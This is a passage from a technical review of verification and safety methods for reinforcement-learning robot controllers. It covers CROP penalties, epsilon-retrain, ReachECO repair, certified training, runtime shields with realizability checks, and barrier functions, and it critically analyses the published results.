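| Collision penalty | 2.17 | 2.58 |

CROP has the lowest sum in both arenas. This is a demanding test for CROP, because the competing violation penalty used hand-written properties of the same kind during training. The individual rates show where the difference comes from:

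| Forbidden action | CROP, moving | Hand-written, moving | CROP, fixed | Hand-written, fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward | 0.09 ± 0.07 | 0.15 ± 0.1 | 0.26 ± 0.2 | 0.40 ± 0.2 |
| Right | 0.45 ± 0.1 | 0.41 ± 0.2 | 0.38 ± 0.1 | 0.35 ± 0.2 |
| Left | 0.43 ± 0.08 | 0.39 ± 0.1 | 0.42 ± 0.2 | 0.35 ± 0.1 |
| Forward and right | 0.36 ± 0.08 | 0.46 ± 0.1 | 0.35 ± 0.1 | 0.39 ± 0.2 |
| Forward and left | 0.33 ± 0.07 | 0.42 ± 0.2 | 0.33 ± 0.1 | 0.40 ± 0.2 |

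Hand-written properties led to lower rates for turning left and right in both arenas, and CROP led to lower rates for the three actions that involve driving forward. Most of the spreads overlap. If the five rates vary independently, the gap between the two methods' summed rates is about 1.4 standard errors with moving obstacles and 0.9 with fixed ones, so it could easily be due to chance. CROP's advantage over the collision penalty is much less likely to be due to chance, at about five standard errors in both arenas, and about 2.5 even if all five rates rise and fall together.

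It is unclear whether the reported violation rates are percentages or fractions. This does not affect the ranking, but it changes how safe the controllers are in absolute terms. The caption describes the rates as percentages, which would mean that CROP's controllers break each property in about a third of one percent of its box. If the rates are fractions, the controllers break each property in about a third of its box. During training, the sampled violation rates of two methods differed by as much as 5.87 percentage points. That fits fractions better, but it is not conclusive because the methods sampled from different boxes.

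#### A cost of 84.9

Marzari and colleagues also tested the controllers in an arena they had not used for training:

| Training method | Goals reached | Cost | Violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| CROP | 8.8 ± 0.8 | 1.8 ± 0.9 | 1.3 ± 0.6 |
| Violation penalty with hand-written properties | 8.2 ± 0.6 | 84.9 ± 28.6 | 79.7 ± 30.7 |
| Lagrangian PPO | 4.0 ± 0.9 | 2.1 ± 1.6 | 1.8 ± 1.3 |
| Collision penalty | 8.4 ± 1.5 | 2.4 ± 0.5 | 2.1 ± 0.5 |

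The controllers trained with hand-written properties reached about as many goals as CROP's, but their cost was 47 times as high. Marzari and colleagues do not explain the difference in cost. They describe CROP as safer than the collision penalty and Lagrangian PPO, but leave the hand-written properties out of that comparison.

One stray run cannot be the cause, because the standard deviation is only a third of the mean. If a single run out of ten had produced all the cost, the standard deviation would be about three times the mean. The robots may have become stuck inside obstacles, where every step adds to the cost. Marzari and colleagues say the robot has to learn to avoid this, but they do not report whether it happened here. The table or the test could also contain a mistake.

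The result is hard to reconcile with the companion study, in which a violation penalty based on hand-written properties and one generated property had a lower cost than the collision penalty (17.9 against 25.5). In the CROP study, the violation penalty's cost was 35 times the collision penalty's. The robots have different sensors, so the costs are not directly comparable, but that does not explain why the ranking reversed. Without an explanation, the 84.9 is weak evidence that generated properties are better than hand-written ones.

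If the figure is correct, it also casts doubt on how well violation rates predict collisions. Corsi et al. (2021), in *Formal Verification of Neural Networks for Safety-Critical Tasks in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, concluded that the violation rate computed by their verifier, ProVe, is a good measure of a trained controller's safety. But the controllers with the cost of 84.9 had the second-lowest verified violation rates in the CROP study. Either the five properties missed the situations where these robots collided, or the robots spent much of their time in the unsafe parts of the boxes.

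For every method, the violation figure is between 72% and 94% of the cost, as one would expect if the program added up the sampled rate after each collision. A robot that collides more often would then get a higher violation figure almost automatically, so the violation column does not independently support the cost column.

#### What "fewer collisions" means

Marzari and colleagues report that CROP led to 11,740 fewer collisions than the collision penalty in the arena with fixed obstacles, and 180 fewer than the hand-written properties. They calculated these figures by multiplying the differences between the violation rates at the end of training, 5.87 and 0.09 percentage points, by about 200,000 sampled states, rather than counting crashes. The robot never visited most of these states, and doubling the number of samples would have doubled the figures for the same controllers. For moving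 obstacles, they converted differences of 5.60 and 2.00 points to 11,200 and 4,000 fewer collisions in the same way.

The companion paper makes the same conversion with about 60,000 samples, but it more accurately calls the results, 1,320 and 2,760, unsafe policy decisions. The cost measures actual collisions better. In the new arena, CROP's cost was only 0.6 lower than the collision penalty's, with standard deviations of 0.9 and 0.5.

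### The 2025 journal article

In their 2025 journal article, Marzari and colleagues report that violation penalties reduced the number of unsafe states robots encountered and outperformed existing methods on standard benchmarks and in navigation tasks with real robots.

The article's probabilistic guarantee covers the accuracy of the sampled violation rate, not the safety of the controller. The estimate can be accurate even when the controller violates a property in half of the property's box. The error limit also depends on whether the guarantee covers one estimate or a whole training run. With 10,000 samples, the 95% error limit is about 1.4 percentage points for a single estimate and about 2.3 points if it must hold for 1,000 estimates at once. Both limits are precise enough for a training penalty.

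In his thesis, Marzari presents the method as an alternative to relying on cost functions. The method avoids learning a function that predicts future costs, but it still needs the cost signal to generate properties.

### Training a controller to be provable

A verifier's bound can give training more information than a count, because it changes smoothly with the network's weights almost everywhere. Suppose $L(\theta)$ is the verifier's lower bound on the safety margin over the whole box. The training algorithm can then minimise

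$$\max(0,\ m - L(\theta)),$$

where $m$ is a small positive number such as 0.001. This quantity is called a loss. As long as it is positive, its slope indicates how to change each weight to raise the bound. When it reaches zero, the margin is at least $m$ everywhere in the box, so the calculation that produced the loss is also a proof.

Loose bounds can lead training to change a controller that is already safe. In the one-input example from the section on verifiers, the margin was $\mathrm{ReLU}(x) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x - 0.5) + b$, and its true minimum on [0, 1] was $b = 0.2$. Interval bound propagation gives a lower bound of $b - 0.5$, so training would have to raise $b$ above 0.5 or change other weights for the proof to succeed. The linear bound equals $b$, so no change is necessary. In a robot, an unnecessarily large margin in one region may make the controller avoid "forward" in nearby states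 where that action would be safe.

Li and colleagues note that the bounds in α,β-CROWN are fully differentiable, so a program can compute their slopes automatically and use them to train controllers that are easy to verify. They distinguish this certified training from counterexample-guided synthesis, in which a verifier searches for a violating state and the program retrains the network with it, repeating until no counterexample remains. Certified training works on the whole box at once, without needing a counterexample first.

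Harapanahalli, Coogan and Davydov (2026), in *Learning Certified Neural Network Controllers Using Contraction and Interval Analysis*, apply the idea to a quadrotor with ten state variables. They train the controller to be contracting, which means that any two trajectories approach each other at least at a fixed exponential rate:

$$d\big(x(t), x'(t)\big) \le e^{-ct}\, d\big(x(0), x'(0)\big).$$

With $c = 0.5$, for example, the distance falls to 37% of its initial value within two seconds. If a gust pushes a contracting quadrotor off its planned path, the controller brings it back. A second neural network defines the distance $d$, and the program trains both networks together.

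To certify contraction over a region, the program has to show that a 10 × 10 matrix satisfies an inequality at every state in it. Bound propagation gives an interval for each of the 100 entries. Testing every combination of interval endpoints would take $2^{100}$ checks, more than $10^{30}$, but an existing theorem shows that $2^{10}$, or 1,024, are enough. A graphics processor can run these checks in parallel.

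How the condition is written also affects whether the proof succeeds. Harapanahalli and colleagues give an example with two algebraically equal expressions for a quantity that must be at most 0. Interval arithmetic puts the first between −5.75 and 1.5 and the second between −5 and 0, so only the second range proves the condition. The first range is looser because its expression uses the same variable more often.

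Training took less than ten minutes, excluding compilation, and produced a controller, a distance function and a region in which the quadrotor provably contracts. The proof does not cover collisions and applies only while the trajectories stay in the region. The number of checks doubles with each additional state variable, so a system with 20 variables would need about a million. The method also requires a smooth model of the dynamics, which the laser robot lacks because its next readings depend on unmapped walls.

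For a property that concerns single decisions, however, the margin depends only on the network, so a program could add the robot's boxes to the loss without any model of the arena. Neither 2023 study tried this. Errors in the properties would do more harm with this loss than with a sampled penalty. If the properties conflict, no controller can bring the loss to zero, and if a merged box covers open floor, successful training produces a controller that provably never drives forward there.

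## Retraining on failure regions and repairing the controller

A violation penalty affects a robot only in the situations the robot reaches. If it hits a pole and starts the next episode at the other end of the arena, it may not meet another pole for a long time. ε-retrain therefore starts some training episodes where the controller has already failed. *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues, 2026) introduces ReachECO, a method for repairing a controller after training. ReachECO tries to prove the controller safe and changes only the decisions that made the proof fail.

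### Restarting where the controller failed

ε-retrain runs alongside an ordinary training algorithm such as PPO:

1. After every step with a positive cost, it stores a small region around the previous state, merging similar regions as described earlier.
2. At the end of the episode, it picks a stored region at random with probability ε and starts the next episode from a random state in it.
3. Otherwise, the next episode starts from a random state anywhere, as usual.

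Here ε is a probability, not the width of a box as in CROP. It starts at 1 and falls linearly, because a controller trained mainly on its failures may learn a policy that does badly elsewhere. Marzari and colleagues describe ε as falling towards 0, but in their experiments it fell to 0.5 over the first three quarters of training and then stayed there. So once the program had stored a region, at least half of episodes started from a past failure on average. Of the three minimum values they tested, 0, 0.25 and 0.5, the highest worked best.

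The simulator must be able to restart in a chosen state. This is harder when a robot's state consists of laser readings, because the simulator cannot set the readings directly and has to put the robot in a place that produces similar ones.

### What the improvement guarantee covers

The guarantee comes from TRPO, a predecessor of PPO. TRPO predicts the return (the discounted sum of rewards) of a new policy $\pi'$ from episodes that the old policy $\pi$ generated. Let $\psi(\pi')$ be the true expected return and $L_\pi(\pi')$ the prediction. If the two policies choose different actions with probability at most $\alpha$ in every state, then

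$$|\psi(\pi') - L_\pi(\pi')| \le \frac{4\alpha^2\gamma k}{(1-\gamma)^2},$$

where $k$ is the largest advantage, meaning the most that a single action can raise or lower the expected return compared with the policy's usual behaviour. If the predicted improvement is larger than this error, the true return must rise.

With restarts, Marzari and colleagues replace $k$ with $(1-\varepsilon)k + \varepsilon k'$, where $k'$ is the largest advantage in episodes that start in a failure region. Ordinary episodes can start anywhere, so $k'$ is at most $k$, and the limit on the error stays the same or shrinks.

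However, the return in this result is an average over both kinds of start. With ε = 0.5, a gain of 3 in episodes from failure regions and a loss of 2 in ordinary episodes count as an improvement of 0.5. The result also covers safety only to the extent that the reward penalizes violations.

The limit is also very loose. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and policies that differ in 1% of their decisions, it allows an error of about four times the largest advantage. Marzari and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that the theory does not hold for most practical deep reinforcement learning algorithms. The theory gives reason to expect that restarts do no harm, but it does not guarantee that any of the controllers they trained improved at every update.

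### Results on four tasks

The evaluation of ε-retrain used 50 training runs for each method on each of four tasks. In two tasks, simulated running robots (Hopper and HalfCheetah) must stay below a speed limit. In the third, the controller balances supply and demand in a small power grid. The fourth is laser navigation with 22 inputs.

In the running tasks, adding ε-retrain to PPO or TRPO clearly reduced the cost but also the return, because the reward in these tasks increases with speed. In navigation, adding it to PPO reduced collisions and increased the return. Adding it to TRPO left the final cost about the same but improved the return.

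The results with a cost limit are more mixed. The table shows the share of training steps in which the controller exceeded its limit:

| Task | Lagrangian PPO | With ε-retrain | Lagrangian TRPO | With ε-retrain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 57% | 4% | 51% | 25% |
| HalfCheetah | 33% | 0% | 17% | 0% |
| Power grid | 44% | 59% | 58% | 79% |
| Navigation | 46% | 44% | 64% | 56% |

Restarting in an unstable grid makes further violations likely, which explains the increase in the third row. Marzari and colleagues report that the controllers still learned to manage the grid better than those trained without restarts. All methods were within their limits by the end of training, and the ordinary Lagrangian controllers earned more reward in the running tasks. In those tasks, restarts are therefore most useful if violations during training are themselves a problem.

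For navigation, they also used a verifier to measure how often the finished controllers chose a speed that would cause a collision in three of the stored regions. The violation rate was lower with ε-retrain in 10 of 12 comparisons. In the third region, it fell from 0.59% to 0.22% for PPO but rose from 0.8% to 1% for TRPO. The regions came from the ε-retrain training runs, so the controllers trained with ε-retrain had practised on such states. The comparison is therefore stronger evidence that practice helps in these regions than that it helps with other failures.

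### Controllers that ReachECO can repair

ReachECO is short for "reachability-derived engineering change order". In chip design, an engineering change order is a small correction to a finished circuit. The method requires a controller that divides the state space into finitely many boxes, called cells, and assigns one action to each.

Kresse and Lampert (2025), in *Differentiable Weightless Controllers*, developed a controller of this kind that standard reinforcement learning algorithms can train. It compares each input with a list of thresholds, feeds the yes-or-no results into small lookup tables, and adds up the tables' outputs to determine the action. With two inputs and 81 thresholds for each, the thresholds divide the input space into $82^2$ = 6,724 cells. The controller's output is constant within each cell, so a verifier doesn't need to bound it there.

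In four of five simulated locomotion tasks, these controllers earned about as much reward as ordinary neural networks. In HalfCheetah, they earned 7,500 compared with 11,500, so the restriction to cells can substantially reduce reward. An engineer who already has an ordinary network would have to train a new controller before using ReachECO.

### From a failed proof to a patch

ReachECO starts with closed-loop reachability analysis, which follows boxes of states through time, and proceeds as follows:

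1. It computes the boxes that the system can reach at each step and splits them at the borders between cells.
2. It stops at the first step where the controller's action could lead from some box into the unsafe set, or into a state from which failure is already known to be unavoidable.
3. For each failing box, it looks for a different action that is safe for one step.
4. If there is none, it goes back to the box one step earlier and looks for a continuation that is safe for two steps, then three, and so on.
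5. It records the continuations it finds as a constraint on the controller.
6. It searches for one assignment of actions to cells that satisfies all constraints.
7. It patches the cells whose actions have changed and resumes the analysis at the earliest step that the change affects.

A continuation is more than a list of actions, because the boxes that follow an action may lie in different cells. For two steps, the search has to establish that

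$$\exists a_0\ \text{safe from } B_0:\quad \forall B_1 \in \mathrm{Succ}(B_0, a_0)\ \ \exists a_1\ \text{safe from } B_1,$$

where $\mathrm{Succ}(B_0, a_0)$ contains all boxes that the system can reach from $B_0$ with action $a_0$. Each further step adds another "for all" and another "there exists", so deep searches become expensive.

The car from the section on trajectories drives at 10 m/s, brakes at 5 m/s² and makes ten decisions a second. If it starts 11.5 metres from a wall and its controller always holds the speed, the analysis finds the collision when the gap is 0.5 metres. Braking there is too late, as it is at 1.5, 2.5 and 3.5 metres. At 4.5 metres, the car has to stay clear of the wall for five steps, until just after the time of the original collision. Full braking achieves this with 12.5 cm to spare, so ReachECO accepts braking from that point.

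But the car is still moving at 7.5 m/s, so this repair has only postponed the crash. When the analysis resumes, it finds the later collision, and the search goes back to 6.5 metres. Further rounds move the start of braking to 10.5 metres, where the car has enough room to stop.

ReachECO can shorten later searches by storing states from which every available action leads to failure. In a test with a car that follows another, this reduced the average time for verification and repair from 163 to 29 seconds. When Kresse and colleagues supplied the exact set of these states in advance, verification and repair took 3 seconds.

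### When repairs conflict

A repair for one failure can contradict a repair for another. Suppose a car is passing between two obstacles, and its controller can assign only one action to a whole cell of states. The car must steer right from the left half of the cell and left from the right half, so no single action is safe throughout the cell, even though every state in it has a safe action. This conflict arises because the cell is too coarse. The safety properties themselves do not conflict, since under the earlier definition they do so only if they forbid every action in a single state.

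ReachECO keeps all the safe continuations it has found for each failure so that it has alternatives when it combines them. A constraint solver then chooses one action per cell. It searches for an assignment that satisfies every constraint and stays as close as possible to the original controller, but it stops after 60 seconds and returns the best one it has found.

If no assignment works, ReachECO takes conflicting constraints from the current round and looks for an intervention one step earlier. In the example, the car might steer slightly to the right before entering the cell, so that only one of the two situations still occurs. Once a constraint reaches the starting states, ReachECO can't move it back and never discards it. ReachECO may discard an older constraint that conflicts with one at the starting states, because the analysis will find the failure behind the older constraint again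 if it still exists. If the constraints at the starting states contradict each other, the result is "unknown".

The patch itself is simple. If $\pi_0$ is the original controller, the repaired one is

$$\pi'(x) = \pi_0(x) + \sum_{q} g_q(x)\,\Delta_q,$$

where the sum runs over the repaired cells, $g_q(x)$ is 1 if $x$ lies in cell $q$ and 0 otherwise, and $\Delta_q$ is the correction to the action. The controller already compares the inputs with the thresholds that define the cells, so the extra circuit can reuse the results and run in parallel without adding any delay.

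### What ReachECO guarantees

Kresse and colleagues prove three results:

- **Soundness.** If ReachECO returns a controller, no trajectory from the given starting states reaches the unsafe set within the period it has checked. If the boxes at one step all lie within those of the step before, the controller is safe forever.
- **Termination.** ReachECO always stops, either with a safe controller or with "unknown".
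- **Relative completeness.** If the search tries every action and some controller with the same cells passes the reachability analysis, ReachECO finds a safe controller.

The procedure terminates because there are finitely many cells and actions, hence finitely many controllers, and each new constraint rules out the controller that just failed. This gives no practical limit on running time, since 6,724 cells with 12 options each allow more than $10^{7000}$ controllers. The theorem also assumes that the constraint solver finds a solution whenever one exists, which a solver with a time limit may not do.

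Completeness is relative because the analysis overestimates where the system can go. ReachECO can return "unknown" even when a safe controller exists, either because the bounds are too loose to prove it safe or because the controller needs finer cells. Trying every action is usually too slow, so the experiments used short lists of candidates, sometimes only full braking. The guarantee then covers only controllers that the listed actions can produce.

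### Three benchmarks

| Task | Controllers | Failures in sampled runs before repair | Cells changed | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive cruise control | 5 | 12% to 33% | 153 on average | 19 s on average |
| Spacecraft docking | 3 | 0%, 0% and 24% | 5, 0 and 3,309 | 15 to 65 min |
| Car with two obstacles | 1 | 0% | 39 | 42 s |

ReachECO obtained a proof for all nine controllers. In cruise control, where it was given only the unsafe set and could use only full braking, the proofs hold for unlimited time. The task is highly simplified, with two inputs and accelerations of up to 100 m/s², about ten times gravity. When repair used the exact set of hopeless states, it raised the average reward from 2,434 to 3,861 because the controllers no longer incurred the collision penalty.

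The docking result is notable because no entrant in the 2025 ARCH-COMP competition could verify the full starting region, and Kresse and colleagues used a larger region. But they also replaced the controller, and one of their three controllers passed without repair, so part of the success comes from cells being easier to analyse than an ordinary network.

The car had no collisions in 1,000 sampled runs, but by the rule for zero violations, its failure rate could still be as high as 0.3%. The analysis found a possible collision after three steps. Some of the repaired cells are in regions the sampled trajectories almost never entered, and Kresse and colleagues cannot say whether the failures there were real or came from loose bounds. The proof is worth the repair in either case, since only 39 of 40,000 cells were changed.

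### New failures elsewhere

Retraining adjusts weights that the network uses in every state. Santa Cruz, Ferlez and Shoukry (2021) point out in *Safe-by-Repair* that changing even a few neurons generally affects the network's response everywhere and can undo an earlier safety guarantee. ε-retrain still starts some episodes in ordinary states, which makes a widespread decline in performance less likely, but it does not check whether the controller still succeeds where it did before.

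Lu, Cleaveland and colleagues (2023) measured this kind of damage in *Repairing Learning-Enabled Controllers While Preserving What Works*. They divided the starting states of an underwater vehicle into 2,000 regions. A verifier could prove 141 of them safe, and 896 contained known failures. They then changed the network's weights at random and kept changes that improved the failing regions. This repaired 730 regions, but 9 of the 141 could no longer be proven safe. In a second task, where a car has to climb out of a valley, the same happened to 29 of 366 proven regions.

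Their own method, ISAR, rejects any change that makes a sampled state in a proven region fail. No region lost its proof in either task. For the underwater vehicle, ISAR still repaired 730 regions, but for the car, this protection reduced the number of repaired regions from 189 to 123. ISAR does not protect regions that have neither a proof nor a known failure. The car task had 11 of these, and the published totals imply that 10 of them contained failures after the repair.

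ReachECO leaves every decision outside the patched cells unchanged. In cruise control, when the hopeless states were known, it changed the action in 8% of sampled states, compared with 97% when Kresse and colleagues fine-tuned the same type of controller on its failures. Fine-tuning an ordinary network changed the action in 48% of states, but many of these changes were tiny, and the average change was as small as ReachECO's.

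Patching one cell can affect distant parts of the system's path, since the new action takes the system to cells it would not otherwise have reached. ReachECO therefore repeats the analysis after each patch, but only for the given starting states. If a car starts elsewhere and enters a patched cell, the new steering command could send it into an obstacle that the original controller would have avoided.

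### Whether the process ends

ε-retrain ends when the training budget runs out, whether or not failures remain, so an engineer has to verify the controller afterwards. If the proof fails, the obvious next step is the counterexample-guided loop from the previous section.

This loop may never finish. Boetius, Leue and Sutter (2023), in *A Robust Optimisation Perspective on Counterexample-Guided Repair of Neural Networks*, prove that it terminates for simple models such as linear classifiers and single ReLU units if the verifier always returns the worst counterexample. They also show that it can run forever on ReLU networks if the precondition is unbounded. They leave open whether it always terminates for bounded preconditions, such as the robot's box.

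If the verifier returns any counterexample rather than the worst one, the guarantee is lost even for simpler problems, but this caused no practical difficulty in the experiments. On ACAS Xu networks, repair was consistently faster with a verifier that stopped at the first counterexample, because finding the worst one took more time than it saved. ReachECO avoids the open question by choosing among finitely many controllers instead of adjusting continuous weights, though it may end without finding a repair.

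### What each method needs to know about the environment

ε-retrain needs a cost signal and a simulator it can restart, but no equations. It therefore suits the laser robot, which has to work among walls that nobody has mapped. Marzari and colleagues transferred controllers trained with TRPO to a real TurtleBot3 and observed that the one trained with ε-retrain took longer, safer routes in difficult situations where the other drove straight into an obstacle. They give no collision counts for these tests.

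For every box and action, ReachECO needs reliable bounds on the next state and on all states in between. Kresse and colleagues derived these bounds separately for each benchmark, and none of the systems has more than four state variables.

Without such bounds, which are missing for the laser robot, an engineer can still patch a cell-based controller to satisfy properties that apply to single decisions. If the robot's controller divided each of its seven inputs into 20 equal intervals, the five-laser property would overlap 1,600 of the 1.28 billion cells. A program could check those 1,600 cells and replace each "forward" with a turn. One pass would be enough, unless other properties forbid both turns in the same cell.

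## Using a set of properties at runtime

An ordinary neural network has no cells to patch, but a second program can still correct its choices while the robot drives. Such a program, called a shield, sits between the controller and the motors and replaces any action that the properties forbid. The simplest kind works directly with the boxes. At every step, it does the following:

1. It finds all properties whose box contains the current state.
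2. It lists the actions that these properties forbid.
3. If the controller's choice is not on the list, the robot carries it out.
4. Otherwise, the robot carries out the permitted action with the highest output.

Suppose the five-laser robot has three hand-written properties, which forbid "forward" if $x_2 \le 0.05$, "left" if $x_1 \le 0.05$ and "right" if $x_3 \le 0.05$. At the counterexample $s'$, $x_1 = 0.07$, $x_2 = 0.04$ and $x_3 = 0.05$, and the network's outputs for forward, left and right are 2.3, 1.9 and 0.8. The properties forbid "forward" and "right" here, so the robot turns left instead of driving into the wall.

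With this check, the robot satisfies every property wherever a permitted action remains, even if the network is untrained. Corsi, Mallik and colleagues (2025) note that methods for building shields treat the learned controller as a black box, so they avoid the scaling problems of verification. A verifier is still useful for measuring the violation rate, since a low rate suggests that the shield will rarely override the network.

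A stored archive of CROP's properties could serve as a shield, although Marzari and colleagues did not use the properties this way and CROP deletes them at the start of every episode. With 10,000 boxes and 23 inputs, each step would take at most 460,000 comparisons, and usually far fewer, because most boxes can be ruled out on one of the first inputs.

### When no action is left

In a dead end, the robot might read

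$$(0.3,\ 0.04,\ 0.03,\ 0.05,\ 0.35,\ 0.4,\ 0).$$

Now all three properties apply, and the shield has nothing to choose from.

If the properties prohibit every action, the easiest remedy is a fallback action, such as stopping. Stopping works for a slow robot among fixed obstacles, but not for a car that is already too close to a wall or a robot in the path of a moving obstacle. An engineer can also remove unnecessary prohibitions. For example, a round robot that turns on the spot cannot hit a wall by turning, so it doesn't need properties that prohibit turning. If every action really is dangerous, the shield can rank them by expected damage, so that a car that can no longer avoid a wall still brakes.

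The most thorough solution is to keep the robot out of such states by forbidding actions that are harmless in themselves but lead to them later.

### Realizability

A set of properties is realizable if a shield can always choose a permitted action, whatever the environment does. If the properties never conflict, the set is realizable. If they conflict in some states, realizability depends on whether the shield can keep the robot away from those states.

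With finitely many states, a program can find out by elimination. Let $W_0$ be the set of states with at least one permitted action. The program then repeatedly removes states from which every permitted action might lead out of the set:

$$W_{n+1} = \{\, s \in W_n : \text{some permitted } a \text{ has } \mathrm{Succ}(s, a) \subseteq W_n \,\},$$

where $\mathrm{Succ}(s, a)$ contains all states that could follow. When nothing more drops out, the properties are realizable from exactly the states that remain. The shield must then permit only actions that keep the robot among them.

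For example, a ten-step corridor might end at a wall and be so narrow that the properties forbid both turns throughout. The state at the wall has no permitted action, so it isn't in $W_0$. One step before the wall, the only permitted action is "forward", so the first round removes that state. Each later round removes the state one step further back, until no corridor states remain. The state at the entrance remains because the robot can still turn away there, but the shield now has to forbid "forward" in that state, although none of the three properties does.

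The robot has no map, however, and its lasers may not reach the end of the corridor, so a dead end can look the same as a passage from the entrance. The engineer has to either keep the robot out of all narrow corridors or let it reverse.

Marzari and colleagues observe in their survey that shields have mostly been demonstrated in small, discrete domains. Laser readings are continuous, so a program cannot list the states one by one. Rodríguez, Amir and colleagues address this in *Shield Synthesis for LTL Modulo Theories* by using linear temporal logic (LTL) extended with arithmetic. LTL is a language for requirements such as "the robot never collides". They treat the robot's operation as a game in which the environment chooses the readings and the shield responds with an action. The requirements are realizable if the shield has a strategy that satisfies them whatever readings the environment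 chooses.

The infinitely many possible readings reduce to finitely many cases because only the truth of each comparison matters. The three properties involve three comparisons, such as $x_2 \le 0.05$, which give eight cases. When all three comparisons are true, the shield has no response, so the set is unrealizable unless the engineer adds a reversing action or an assumption that the three readings are never this low together. If the robot meets a dead end anyway, the assumption is false and the guarantee no longer applies.

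In *Realizable Continuous-Space Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Kim, Corsi and colleagues (2025) apply such a check before deployment to robots with continuous states and actions. If the check fails, the engineer has to revise the requirements. Testing is a poor substitute because it can miss dead ends. Kim and colleagues ran one set of requirements for 500 episodes without reaching a dead end, but the check showed that the requirements were unrealizable. By the rule for zero violations, 500 clean episodes are compatible with a dead end in up to 0.6% of episodes. In *Explanations for Unrealizability of Infinite-State Safety Shields*, Rodríguez, Shaik and colleagues (2025) developed a way to explain why a set of requirements fails the check, which helps the engineer decide what to change.

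Kim and colleagues also found that a shield that prevents only collisions can leave the robot oscillating. For instance, the shield may repeatedly turn the robot left at a wall, and the controller may turn it back towards the goal each time. They therefore allow shields with memory of earlier steps, which can also forbid such loops. This makes the realizability check more important, because every ban on repetition removes actions that the robot may need later. Since the robot's speed and turning rate are continuous, their shield replaces an unsafe action with the closest permitted one.

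### Calling the shield only where it is needed

A shield that solves a logical problem at every step can take much longer than the network it supervises. Corsi, Amir and colleagues (2024), in *Verification-Guided Shielding for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, reduce this cost by first finding out where the controller is safe without a shield:

1. ε-ProVe splits the input space into boxes and uses samples to judge each one safe or unsafe.
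2. The verifier Marabou checks the boxes judged safe. If it finds a counterexample, the box moves to the unsafe list.
3. A clustering algorithm merges neighbouring unsafe boxes into fewer, larger regions.
4. At runtime, the program calls the shield only if the current state lies in one of these regions.

Marabou has proved that the controller's choice satisfies the properties everywhere outside the listed regions, so skipping the shield there does not weaken the guarantee. This holds only if the robot always carries out the action the network computes. If it sometimes picks random actions, as PPO does during training, the proof does not cover them.

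Corsi and colleagues tested the method on two tasks. In Particle World, an agent moves in one of four directions, with a distance sensor for each. It must never take a step longer than the free distance in that direction. The agent has no momentum, so if every step is safe, the whole trajectory is too. In Mapless Navigation, a robot with seven lasers controls its speed and turning rate. For each task, they trained more than 250 controllers and selected the five best. None of the five Particle World controllers collided in 100 test runs, but Marabou found unsafe choices in all five.

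The table gives the range over the five controllers. The last two columns compare the time per episode with the time without any shield.

| Task | Steps with a shield call | Time, shield always on | Time, guided shield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Particle World | 29% to 45% | 31 to 40 times | 13 to 22 times |
| Mapless Navigation | 1% to 62% | 4.4 to 4.8 times | 1.5 to 3.6 times |

On average, the guided shield avoided 65% of the calls in Particle World and 76% in Mapless Navigation. Results varied widely in Mapless Navigation, where three controllers needed the shield in fewer than 4% of steps and the other two needed it in more than half.

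The larger saving also comes with a weaker guarantee. Corsi and colleagues skipped the Marabou step for navigation to save time, so up to 0.5% of each box judged safe may still be unsafe. In Particle World, the Marabou step took 1.4 to 2.3 hours per controller, even though the networks had only two layers of 16 units.

#### Unnecessary calls

When the shield was always on in Particle World, it changed the controller's action in about 8.5% of steps. The guided shield ran in about 35% of steps, so roughly three quarters of its calls were probably unnecessary. This is partly because a box counts as unsafe if it contains even one bad state, and partly because clustering adds the safe states between neighbouring boxes. Neither can cause the program to miss a bad state.

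Clustering is worthwhile because looking up the state among some 60,000 unsafe boxes also takes time, whereas the network in Particle World needs only 448 multiplications per decision. If running the network takes one unit of time, a step takes about

$$1 + L + aS,$$

where $L$ is the time for the lookup, $S$ the time for a shield call, and $a$ the share of steps with a call. Merging more boxes lowers $L$ but raises $a$. If the program merged everything into one region that covered the whole input space, the shield would always be on.

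For one Particle World controller, a permanent shield made episodes 40 times as long, so $S$ is about 39. With shield calls in 28.6% of steps, the formula gives $12.2 + L$. The measured value was 14.1, so $L$ is about 1.9, which means the lookup takes about twice as long as the network itself.

Corsi and colleagues encoded 1,000 formulas in each shield and state that this number affects the absolute overhead but not the relative saving. This is only approximately true, because the guided shield's lookup takes the same time however simple the shield is. If a shield call took 2 units instead of 39, a permanent shield would need 3 units per step and the guided shield about 3.5. The method is therefore little use for the simple box check, which is also just a lookup.

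One of the navigation properties also shows how easily a requirement becomes unrealizable. It requires the front reading minus 0.17 to be at least 0.015 times the speed output. At a reading of 0.16, even standing still violates the property, so the robot would have to reverse. If 0.17 is the distance from the laser to the robot's edge, the conflict is harmless, because such a reading occurs only after a collision. But a realizability check that allows all readings from 0 to 1 would fail unless the robot can reverse fast enough.

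### A barrier function from unsafe regions

Collisions recorded in training can also help build a runtime safeguard. In *Designing Control Barrier Function via Probabilistic Enumeration for Safe Reinforcement Learning Navigation*, Marzari, Trotti and colleagues (2025) record the state and action behind each collision, as CROP does. After training, they define a property by hand for the neighbourhood of each recorded state. ε-ProVe then lists the parts of each neighbourhood where the controller makes the unsafe choice.

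They use these regions to design a barrier function, which must not fall below zero:

$$h = \lVert p - p_{\text{obs}} \rVert^2 - d_{\text{safe}}^2 .$$

Here $p$ is the robot's position, $p_{\text{obs}}$ is the position of an obstacle that the sensors detect, and $d_{\text{safe}}$ is the distance to keep. At every step, a program looks for the smallest change to the controller's speed and turning rate that satisfies $\dot h + \alpha h \ge 0$, where $\dot h$ is the rate of change of $h$. If the controller's action already satisfies this condition, the program leaves it unchanged. A separate low-level controller then produces the motor commands.

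Suppose an obstacle is straight ahead, $d_{\text{safe}}$ is 0.3 metres and $\alpha$ is 1 per second. At distance $D$, the condition limits the speed to

$$v \le \frac{D^2 - 0.3^2}{2D}.$$

At 0.5 metres the limit is 0.16 m/s, so if the controller outputs 0.2 m/s, the program subtracts 0.04 m/s. At 0.4 metres the limit is about 0.09 m/s, and at 0.3 metres the robot has to stop. The barrier slows the robot down gradually, whereas the box check does nothing until the robot enters a box and then replaces the whole action.

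#### Problems in the construction

The unsafe regions enter the formula through $d_{\text{safe}}$, which Marzari and colleagues define as

$$d_{\text{safe}} = \max\big(\sigma,\ \lVert p - p_{\text{area}} \rVert^2\big),$$

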